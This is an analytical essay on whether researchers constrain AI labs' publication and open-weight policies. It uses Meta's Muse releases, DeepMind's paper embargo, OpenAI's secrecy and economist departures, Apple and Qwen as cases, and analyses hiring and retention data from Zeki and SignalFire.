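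When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, it had not yet published the weights of 1.2. It still planned to do so, but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On October 12 it introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Customers could use them only through Meta's API and its programming tool, Muse Code, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

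Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identified as Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta gave it extra safety training because people who download a model can run it without the company's filters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the company released the model because everyone should have access to the best models and because open weights help safety research.

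Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta offered on August 10, but the company waited 66 days to release its weights, until two newer generations had overtaken it. Zuckerberg had written in his essay that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Suppose a model earns $100 million a month while it is Meta's best and $10 million a month after a better one replaces it. By waiting for the replacement before releasing the weights, Meta puts $10 million a month at risk instead of $100 million.

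The licence also protects Meta's sales. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explained that a company whose whole business makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to offer products based on the model. Smaller companies must display the words "Built with Muse" and follow Meta's rules on acceptable use. The $20 million limit affects many ordinary large firms, unlike the Llama 2 licence's limit of 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few giants. Lambert noted that the licence permits internal research and applications, and he expected many people to ignore the other terms.

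Meta has not opened everything since. Its next model, Muse Ember, came out on November 9. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promoted it as better value than small models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and TrustList's *Muse Ember* found no mention of open weights. Ember is small and cheap by Meta's standards, so size alone does not determine which models the company opens. Meta seems to be withholding the weights of the models it most wants to sell.

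### Did researchers constrain Meta?

One explanation of this history is that Meta stayed open because it needed to keep the researchers who cared about openness. If so, those researchers should have been able to block the turn to closed models, or make it very damaging to the company, and openness should not have returned after its leading advocates left. The other explanation is that Meta's leaders set the policy according to what they thought was in the company's interests. In that case, Meta could close when they thought secrecy would help the company and reopen when they changed their minds, whoever was still working there.

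Researchers did not block the change. LeCun was the company's most famous scientist, and neither his objections nor his departure stopped it. Whether the change hurt Meta is harder to judge. Meta spent heavily on new staff, but mainly because Llama 4 had failed, and the spending began before Meta closed its models. By October 2026 Lambert placed Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Meta had therefore caught up within a year of LeCun's announcement that he was leaving.

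The departures may still have hurt Meta. Much of FAIR's work was on problems that might take a decade to reach a product, and LeCun was working on alternatives to language models. A 2026 benchmark won't show any loss there. But researchers have little power over what executives do now if those executives won't see the harm from their leaving for ten years.

The return to open weights also counts against the first explanation. Pineau and LeCun had both left by then, and Wang, who had arrived as Meta turned away from openness, announced the new open model. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presented it as a response to Chinese developers, who had come to dominate open-weight models.

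However, the second explanation is too easy to support, because almost any decision a chief executive makes can look like a calculation afterwards. A better test is whether Meta acted as one would expect from the reasons Zuckerberg gave in 2024. He said then that openness would do little harm to Meta's business because the company did not sell its models and rivals would have similar ones anyway.

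Meta's decisions of October 2026 pass this test well. Meta was now selling access to its models, so it kept the newest ones to itself. It released an older one that, by Lambert's account, was weaker than Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose weights people could already download. Customers who wanted a strong open model did not need Meta's, so Meta lost little by giving it away.

Leadership's calculation explains the closure in April 2026 less well. Muse Spark was in fourth place and Meta had barely begun to offer it to other companies, so by the reasoning of 2024 Meta should have had little to lose by releasing it. Zuckerberg may have been protecting future sales or the new training methods. The new division may also not have had time to prepare a safe open version, which would fit his later remark that releases could resume once the division was up and running. Leadership's calculation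 is still the better explanation, but nobody outside Meta has seen the calculation for that model.

### What influence researchers may have had

The Llama 2 debates are the main evidence that researchers have some influence. They suggest that researchers can affect a policy while leaders are still undecided. By 2025 Zuckerberg had a clearer idea of what he wanted, and LeCun was in a weaker position to argue.

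The early success of LeCun and his allies may also have influenced Meta after they left. After Llama 2, start-ups built businesses on Meta's models, and Zuckerberg defended openness in public so often that abandoning it for good would have been embarrassing. This may have made him more willing to return to open releases in 2026, but the effect would be very hard to distinguish from that of his own belief that openness was good for Meta.

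Staff who stayed may also have pressed for open models. Meta still employed many people who had worked on Llama and PyTorch, and they could have argued for a release in meetings that nobody has described. Neither Zuckerberg's essay nor the reports by Axios and Nolan mention such pressure, but that is weak evidence against it, since a chief executive rarely announces that his employees persuaded him.

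Recruitment may also have motivated Meta's return to open weights. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2024 that openness helped Meta hire, and by 2025 the company was keeping a smaller share of its AI staff than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He did not mention hiring as a reason for the return, but he had little reason to advertise a staffing problem. If recruitment did matter, the two explanations overlap, because Meta's leaders were considering researchers' preferences, as Apple's seem to have done in 2016.

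Reopening may help Meta's hiring only a little, because Zuckerberg committed the company to releasing just "some" models and gave no rule for choosing them. He did write that no one person should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them. By his description, the board can stop an unsafe release but does not have to approve one that researchers want. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

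His essay did not mention FAIR's papers. Meta introduced the extra review of papers several months before the first closed Muse model. It has since released some weights again, but has not announced that the review has ended. This order makes commercial sense if a paper describes a method that Meta still uses, while the weights belong to a model it has already replaced. The review matters more than the release of Muse Spark Open to a researcher who wants credit for her own work.

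## How staff responded when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs restricted publication

Google DeepMind tightened its review of papers several months before Meta did, and OpenAI had stopped describing how it built its best models long before that. Some researchers at both labs objected and some left, but neither lab is known to have withdrawn its restrictions in response. The table compares these cases with a dispute at Apple over releasing models and with the departures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which may have been unrelated to openness.

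| Lab | What the lab restricted | Reason given | What staff did | Whether the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Papers on generative AI that could help rivals or embarrass Google | Competition, and less wasted work | Complained to a newspaper; some left | No reported change by August 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nearly all details of how it built GPT-4 | Competition and safety | No known organised protest | No, for its best models |
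| OpenAI, 2025 | Economic research with bad news about AI, according to former staff | OpenAI denied suppressing research | At least two people left | Disputed whether there was a restriction |
| Apple, 2025 | Weights of several models | Others had released enough models already | Asked for a release; several people later left | No reported change |
| Alibaba, 2026 | No new restriction confirmed | None | Questioned executives; several leaders left | Does not apply |

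### DeepMind puts products first

For years after buying DeepMind, Google let it operate fairly independently. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), a former employee said the lab had "bought academia" by hiring professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities. The early premise, the former employee said, was that these hires would only do research and would not have to make money.

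In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to keep up with competitors (Alba and Love, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, 2023). The merged lab set out to build Gemini. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traced the later limits on publishing to this merger and reported that teams working on commercial Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams.

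A lab can reduce publishing without any rule about papers by limiting researchers' computing time. A researcher who can't run an experiment has nothing to submit, so no manager has to reject a paper. Staff would also find this hard to protest, because the company can truthfully say that it has a limited supply of chips and must divide them somehow.

DeepMind's researchers disagreed about the change. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years there, told Smith that morale was low among some frontier researchers, who felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". But he thought the change was right, and said he would have been more worried if Google had not made it. Another scientist left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive. Arthur Mensch, who left and co-founded the French company Mistral, had nearly the opposite complaint, that DeepMind was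 "not innovative enough". Leaving DeepMind in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that someone wanted open publication, unless they gave that as a reason.

### The 2025 embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some of these papers could have helped competitors, and others would have embarrassed Google, for example by showing that Gemini did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* cited three former DeepMind scientists on the lab's reluctance to release either kind.

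DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily, it blocked a few that revealed weaknesses in other companies' models because it did not want to seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identified OpenAI as one of those companies. Protecting Google's methods can't explain why DeepMind blocked these papers, since a paper about a flaw in another company's model need not reveal anything about Gemini.

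Márquez recounted in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one DeepMind researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper to everyone today. The 2017 paper introduced the design behind OpenAI's GPT models and Google's own. ChatGPT came out more than five years later, so a six-month embargo on the paper would probably have changed little for Google. The researcher seems to have meant that the lab would now keep such an idea secret for much longer, or permanently.

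An embargo can still hurt a paper's author, because in a field that moves this fast, a competitor may well publish the same idea within six months and get the credit. If DeepMind blocks the paper, the author gets no public credit at all. An anonymous researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer", and ITdaily reported that the limits were the direct reason some people left. A former DeepMind scientist complained instead that the company had come to care less about releasing research for the public good.

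Google could more easily compensate a researcher worried about her career than one who objected on principle, and it did use money to retain staff. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that some staff had received large retention and equity bonuses, and that the company had also raised pay while Meta was making offers to its researchers. Those payments were a response to poaching in general, so they don't show that Google was trying to make up for lost publications.

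DeepMind said in 2025 that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* draws on the same newspaper report to summarise the case for the new rules, which is that early vetting saves researchers from working for months on writing a paper that is unlikely to be approved. DeepMind also pointed out that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

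Early vetting probably saves some people from wasted work. It also makes the restriction harder to measure, because a researcher who drops an idea after a discouraging meeting never writes a paper for the lab to block. A lab that went from 900 papers a year to 500 would still be publishing hundreds, and the total wouldn't show whether the missing papers were the important ones.

A better measure would be DeepMind's share of the papers that other researchers use most. Smith cited an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha, which found that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. Repeating the count for 2025 would help, although citations take time to build up and the merger with Google Brain changed which papers belong to the lab. No public count seems to compare DeepMind's output before and after the new rules on equal terms.

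The rules still appear to be in place, as Nolan described them in late August 2026 without mentioning any relaxation. In July the Financial Times reported that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had changed assignments within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and won two DeepMind scientists a share of a Nobel Prize, so its authors were among the lab's best advertisements for open science. Some moved to work related to Gemini, where publishing is hardest. Others moved to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion and may publish as much as before.

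### Why DeepMind's staff organised over weapons and not over papers

DeepMind's staff have shown that they can act together. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including some senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider. In May a group in London began a campaign for union recognition, and in June Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned over the deal. Nolan reported that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

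The union campaign grew out of Google's decision in February 2025 to drop a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The embargo became public two months later, so many of the same people must have faced both changes at about the same time. Reporters have described no comparable letter, resignation campaign or union demand about publication.

Most of the London staff had signed a promise not to disparage the company, which may have discouraged some complaints. The promise can't be the whole explanation, because researchers still criticised the Pentagon deal in public. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, wrote that the deal made him "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab.

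Many people presumably care more about weapons than about papers. The embargo also affected only part of the lab, so a biologist or a robotics researcher could publish much as before and had less reason to join a protest. A researcher who wants to publish can move to a more open employer, but leaving Google won't stop the Pentagon from using Gemini. Leaving, which Hirschman calls exit, works better for someone who has lost a personal benefit than for someone who objects to what the organisation does to other people. A lab that restricts papers may therefore lose its unhappiest authors one at a time without facing a protest.

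### OpenAI's retreat from its founding promise

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, in papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This wording left OpenAI free to decide which papers went out, but a recruit could reasonably have taken it to mean that publishing would be normal.

OpenAI later set out when it might withhold information. In a mission statement from when it had 60 full-time staff, it wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It added that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping some things private. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

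So by 2018 OpenAI had warned any researcher who read these documents that it would publish less, and had given safety as the reason. Ilya Sutskever had written much the same privately to the other founders in 2016, but he had also mentioned recruitment, which the public documents did not.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave only a sentence or two of general description and no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the main reason was to stop competitors from copying OpenAI's work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm.

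Sutskever's explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier promise about private benefit. OpenAI could answer that the benefit was not entirely private, because it needed the income from GPT-4 to pay for its mission. That argument has some merit, since training such models is very expensive, but it would also justify almost any commercial secret. This makes the promise nearly worthless to a researcher who had relied on it.

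Most public complaints came from outside OpenAI. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the start-up Nomic AI, joked that OpenAI had written 98 pages while disclosing nothing about its training data. There is no well-known account of a staff protest at the time. This may be because OpenAI's most senior scientist defended the secrecy himself, whereas LeCun argued for openness at Meta. The researchers who cared most about publishing may also have left earlier, or never joined, because OpenAI had been saying for five years that it would publish less.

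OpenAI has kept the details of its leading models private since then. It became slightly more open in August 2025, when it released the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, but outsiders still did not learn how it trained its best models.

### The economists who left OpenAI

Later disputes at OpenAI were about research that would not have helped anyone build a better model. Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company's work was now reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He had other reasons for leaving too.

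Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, and he thought it reasonable for a company to have some. His experience suggests that researchers can't rely on having a say in the rules to keep a lab open. Even if the rules they help write are sensible, review may get slower and more cautious as the company grows, because each new reviewer has something else to worry about. His field also included policy research, which OpenAI's charter had said would become more important to share.

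OpenAI's economists had recently been part of Brundage's group. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that they moved under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist, who reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a well-known political damage-control expert. An executive responsible for OpenAI's public reputation was therefore above the people studying whether its products would put others out of work, though this doesn't prove that anyone interfered with the research.

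Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left OpenAI in September 2025, telling colleagues in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarised WIRED's reporting, said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing bad news, such as evidence of job losses.

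After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world, people expected it "to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, reported that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects. Taken literally, this is reasonable for an executive to want, but it becomes a restriction if economists have to wait for a solution before publishing research on a problem.

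An OpenAI spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis was rigorous.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a team published all five studies it finished last year. This year it finishes ten, six that make AI look good and four that make it look bad, and it publishes only the six. It has published more than before, and each paper may be sound, but readers see no evidence of harm. Nobody could detect this from the number of papers. The accusation is difficult to check because none of these accounts includes an example of a study that OpenAI blocked. Still, two departures and several sources make it more credible than a single complaint would be.

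OpenAI now also brings in outside economists, such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University, who work with the team part-time and lead their own projects. This could make the research more independent, because professors still have their university posts and can walk away from a dispute over publication more easily than full-time employees can. The best evidence of that independence would be a paper by one of these economists that OpenAI would have preferred not to see published.

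### Apple refuses to release its models

Apple had let its AI researchers publish papers since 2016, partly to help it hire, but they did not get to decide whether its models were released. In early 2025, the team that built Apple's AI models wanted to release several of them as open-source software. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, refused in an email to the team's leader, Ruoming Pang, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Federighi wrote that other companies had already released plenty of open models to encourage research.

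Federighi also feared that the release would make the public think Apple was making too many compromises to fit its models onto phones. The models lost much of their performance when Apple shrank them to run on iPhones, and anyone who downloaded them could have measured the difference. The researchers, however, hoped that outsiders would help improve the models.

Pang left for Meta that July, as Gurman reported in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (2025). Two senior colleagues, Mark Lee and Tom Gunter, also moved there. These moves are not clear evidence that researchers leave closed companies for open ones. Pang's package was reportedly worth more than $200 million, according to iClarified, and the Meta division he joined later withheld the weights of its first model.

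Apple's researchers had other grievances too. 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here's why it didn't* reports that they had heard only praise for their work until the company announced delays to Siri, and then learned that it might use other companies' models instead of theirs. Apple told those who remained that it was reconsidering their pay, but there are no reports that it reconsidered its decision not to open-source the models. If most of the researchers who left did so for money, pay may have been the right thing to change, so the case is weak evidence of how strongly they felt about open models.

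### The departures from Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team makes some of the world's most popular open-weight models, though Alibaba also sells Qwen models with private weights. Lin Junyang, the team's technical lead, resigned on March 3, 2026. Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of training, left the same day, and the head of Qwen's coding models had joined Meta in January, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*.

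Lin had been central to releasing Qwen's weights, so when he resigned, some people wondered whether Alibaba was about to close its models. There is little reason to think it had already done so, because the team had released another set of small open models the day before, according to Caixin Global (2026).

A reorganisation is the better-supported explanation for Lin's resignation. TechNode (2026) reported that Alibaba was planning to rearrange the teams that developed its models. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, thought Lin might have resigned because Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but could not confirm it. Caixin Global (2026) also mentioned disagreements over strategy. Those might have included openness, but nobody has shown that they did.

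About 12 hours after Lin, the tech lead of Alibaba's Qwen, announced his resignation, the researcher Liu Dayiheng put team members' questions to management at a meeting, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, apologised for communicating badly about shortages of computing power. When someone asked whether Lin could return, the head of human resources said that the company would not put anyone on a pedestal or keep people at any cost, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down*.

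In September, after several more reorganisations, Alibaba made Liu the head of the Qwen models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. So speaking up did not ruin his career there, and the team got a leader who had represented it. But the company did not give way on any of the decisions known to have caused the dispute. Even if Lin left over openness, his departure did not persuade Alibaba to take him back on his own terms.

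### Where labs have given way

Labs have made concessions mainly where they had little to lose. Apple now allows papers and Meta has released some weights again, but both still decide what to withhold. Google changed the speech clauses in new employees' contracts, but the change does not oblige it to reveal its methods. DeepMind and OpenAI still protect the methods behind their best models, where a concession could help competitors most.

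The public record probably understates how often staff succeed. If a researcher argues with her manager and wins approval for a paper, the paper comes out and no journalist hears about the argument. Researchers whose papers a lab blocks have more reason to talk to a newspaper. DeepMind may have softened many individual decisions since April 2025 without changing the rule.

### Does selective publication reduce resistance?

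Many labs now let staff publish in some areas but withhold work in others, usually the methods behind their best models. Anthropic, the clearest example, publishes a good deal of research on safety and on how its models work internally, but it keeps Claude's weights and much of what it knows about training private.

Restricting only some papers should reduce resistance. Suppose a ban on all papers would anger 100 of a lab's researchers. If the lab bans only papers on training methods, and 30 of the 100 work on training, the other 70 can go on building their reputations by publishing. Some of them may still object on principle, but they no longer have a personal reason to complain. Compensating the remaining 30 is easier than compensating all 100, although they may also be the researchers the lab most needs to keep.

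A lab can become more open in one area while becoming less open in another. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, invited work that was too early or narrow for a full paper and that the company would not otherwise have published. That is an improvement for safety researchers, regardless of what OpenAI withholds about training.

Anthropic's success in hiring suggests that many researchers will accept selective publication. More people who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic than to any other company, according to Nolan, even though Anthropic is no more willing than DeepMind to give away its best model. They may be going for its stock or its mission, so their choice shows only that selective publication did not put them off.

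People also accept a restriction in a new job more easily than they give up a freedom in their current one. People who join Anthropic can see which subjects it publishes on. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab". A restriction that causes little trouble at Anthropic could feel like a broken promise to those earlier DeepMind employees, and it would take years for newer employees to replace them.

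Safety concerns can also make secrecy more acceptable to researchers. A researcher who normally believes in openness may still want her employer to withhold a training method if she thinks publishing it would help a careless company build a dangerous model. But she has to trust that safety is the lab's reason, because a lab often has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold the same details. A lab that withheld only what was dangerous would still publish harmless methods that helped its rivals, such as a cheaper way to transcribe speech. In 2023 Sutskever candidly ranked competition ahead of safety as a reason for secrecy, which made the safety argument less persuasive to such a researcher.

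Selective publication seems to work worst when a lab withholds findings because they are embarrassing. Scientists who can't describe a training method can still be honest about everything else, but those who may publish only good news are helping to mislead people, even if they get a bonus. Brundage and Cunningham both studied the effects of AI rather than how to train it, and some of the DeepMind papers that caused frustration made unflattering comparisons. There are only a few cases, but they suggest that a lab should expect more principled opposition when it hides bad results than when it protects a valuable technique.

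Public debate about jobs has not put Anthropic's willingness to share bad news to an equally hard test. eWeek contrasted OpenAI's caution with repeated warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could automate large amounts of office work. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Whether or not that was fair, a warning about AI in general can make a company look responsible and its product look powerful. An Anthropic economist who found that Claude in particular was making its customers' workers worse off would be much closer to Cunningham's position.

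## What data on hiring and departures show

Counts of everyone a lab hires and loses are better evidence than press reports of whether restricting publication drives people away, because reporters mostly hear from AI researchers who are famous or unhappy. Two firms have published such counts, built largely from public career profiles, which record where people work but not why they moved.

### Zeki's figures for DeepMind

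Zeki Data, a British company that collects data on technical workers, shared its latest analysis with Nolan in August 2026. The analysis tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and people in similar roles, and left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. The count may miss some people because it relies on public information.

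Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 the lab made 49% of all research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki found no sharper regional drop at any other major lab. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research.

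This is the best statistical evidence that restricting publication hurts a lab, but neither figure measures how likely a researcher was to leave. If a lab loses 100 researchers every year but hires 1,200 people one year and 200 in a later year, its ratio of hires to departures falls from 12 to 2 even though no more people are leaving. Hiring could fall because publication rules put off applicants, or because the lab has a smaller hiring budget.

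The European figure has a similar problem, because a lab's share of hires falls when other companies hire more. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If European hiring grew at that rate for three years, 1,000 hires a year would have become about 1,860. DeepMind's hires would have fallen from 490 to about 346, or by 29%, while its share fell by 62%.

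DeepMind is also still growing. Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, said in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026) that it had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. He had an interest in reassuring investors, but Zeki's figures also show that DeepMind gains more researchers than it loses.

### Did the fall begin before the rules?

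The Financial Times reported DeepMind's new rules in April 2025, but the lab may already have been applying them for some time. The published ratios cover only the beginning and end of the period, so they don't show when the fall happened. If the ratio dropped by the same amount every quarter, it was already below 7 by early 2025, and more than half of the fall came before the Financial Times report. If it stayed near 12 until then, the rules are a much more plausible cause. Hurd presumably has the figures in between, and he says the fall coincided with the rules.

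The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in May 2025 that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) said some of this was to be expected, because DeepMind was larger and had many long-serving staff. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another, and everyone is equally likely to switch, five people will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves to the larger.

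Other evidence suggests that DeepMind was still in a strong position. On April 30, 2025, the same month the rules became public, Zeki Data predicted in *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* that Google's concentration of talent would prepare it to dominate language models. This doesn't rule out an earlier fall in the ratio, because a lab can have the most talented staff and still be hiring more slowly than before.

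The starting ratio of 12 to 1, which Zeki found for the second quarter of 2023, may also be too high. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that April, and it is unclear whether Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals at DeepMind. If it did, the merger temporarily raised the ratio, and part of the later fall reflects the end of that effect.

It is also hard to say when the restriction itself began, because companies' share of AI papers had been falling for several years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14% since 2020, and suggested that large companies might be publishing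 more through their own channels. The shares could also have fallen because universities were producing more papers.

DeepMind had begun losing people to Anthropic before its rules became public, but we have no good estimate of how much of the fall in its ratio came later. If managers were already discouraging papers in 2023 or 2024, some researchers may have left for that reason before there was a formal rule.

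### Anthropic's success without openness

Anthropic's record is the strongest evidence against Zeki's explanation. If secrecy alone drove researchers away, Anthropic should have done badly, because it keeps Claude's weights and its main training methods private. Yet by Zeki's count, it hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

Much of Anthropic's lead comes from its rapid growth, however. Let g be a lab's growth over a year and d the share of its staff who leave, both measured against its headcount at the start of the year. The lab must hire g + d to replace the leavers and grow, so its ratio of arrivals to departures is

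R = (g + d)/d = 1 + g/d,

which means that

d = g/(R − 1).

Zeki put Anthropic's growth in research and engineering staff at 152% a year. At 22 hires per departure, that implies about 7% of its staff left in a year. OpenAI grew by 97% a year, which implies about 21% left. These are rough estimates because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. A lab that also lost 7% of its staff but grew at DeepMind's rate of 27% a year would have a ratio of just under 5. Growth could therefore explain most of the gap between Anthropic's ratio of 22 and DeepMind's ratio of 2.

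The ratio of arrivals to departures also depends heavily on which jobs one counts. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers only two to three times as fast as they were losing them. Zeki's figure for Meta is similar, at two arrivals for each departure, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). But Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is at least seven times SignalFire's. SignalFire counted ordinary software engineers, while Zeki concentrated on research and advanced engineering, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

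Retention rates are easier to interpret because growth doesn't raise them automatically. SignalFire calculated the share of new employees still at each company two years after joining.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in mid-2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |
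| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not given | 64%, for the whole company |

SignalFire's 64% retention rate for Meta includes people who sell advertising or run the offices, because SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees on LinkedIn. The figure therefore can't show whether Meta kept its AI researchers better or worse than other labs did. Datamation's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Shocks Meta With Exit Plan* (2025) nevertheless presented it as the retention rate for Meta's AI talent.

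The people in this comparison joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Their first two years were mostly over before DeepMind's rules became public, so the 78% is a useful baseline but doesn't measure the rules' effect. The two-point difference between DeepMind and Anthropic means little. If Anthropic hired 200 people in that period, chance could easily have moved its rate by three points. SignalFire did not update these rates in its 2026 report.

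SignalFire also compared more than 20 large technology companies and found a slightly negative correlation, −0.27, between how active a company was in open-source software and how long its engineers stayed. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that large would still turn up by chance roughly one time in four with about 20 companies. The same study found that companies active in open source attracted stronger engineers, but rich companies may find it easier both to give software away and to hire well. Openness may therefore help a company more with recruiting than with keeping people, though the study looked at code and mostly at ordinary software engineers.

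Anthropic's record doesn't show that researchers are indifferent to openness. Those who care most about it may never have applied, and Anthropic might have hired the same people for less money if it had been more open.

### Three tests for a departure

A departure is stronger evidence that a restriction drove someone away if it came after the restriction, and stronger still if the person went somewhere that allowed more publication or released more models. If the restriction is the cause, researchers who care a great deal about publishing should leave at higher rates than colleagues who don't.

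None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A researcher may leave early because she can see a restriction coming, or late because she is waiting for stock to vest. Noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, can also delay a move. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict ones. Someone who decided to leave DeepMind in April 2025 might not have started her next job until 2026.

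Whether a new employer is more open depends on the researcher's field. A DeepMind researcher who wants to publish training methods would be no better off at Anthropic, but a safety researcher might publish more there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the leading labs were disclosing less, so a researcher who wants to work on the largest models may have nowhere more open to go.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They left after the rules became public, but the three companies that hired this 60% also protect their best methods, and Meta had recently added its own review of papers. The other 40% could include both academics who publish everything and founders of secretive start-ups. One would need the same breakdown for 2023 or 2024 to tell whether the rules changed where people went.

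There is even less evidence on whether the people who cared most about publishing were more likely to leave. Hurd said that "more research-heavy people" had become interested in opportunities elsewhere, and that an unusual number were starting companies. That is consistent with people leaving over publication, but he was summarizing a trend and gave no departure rates for research-heavy staff or their colleagues.

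Zeki found that specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its new arrivals. DeepMind gained strength in robotics and in machine learning for science. This is roughly what one would expect if the rules were responsible, since they applied mainly to generative AI.

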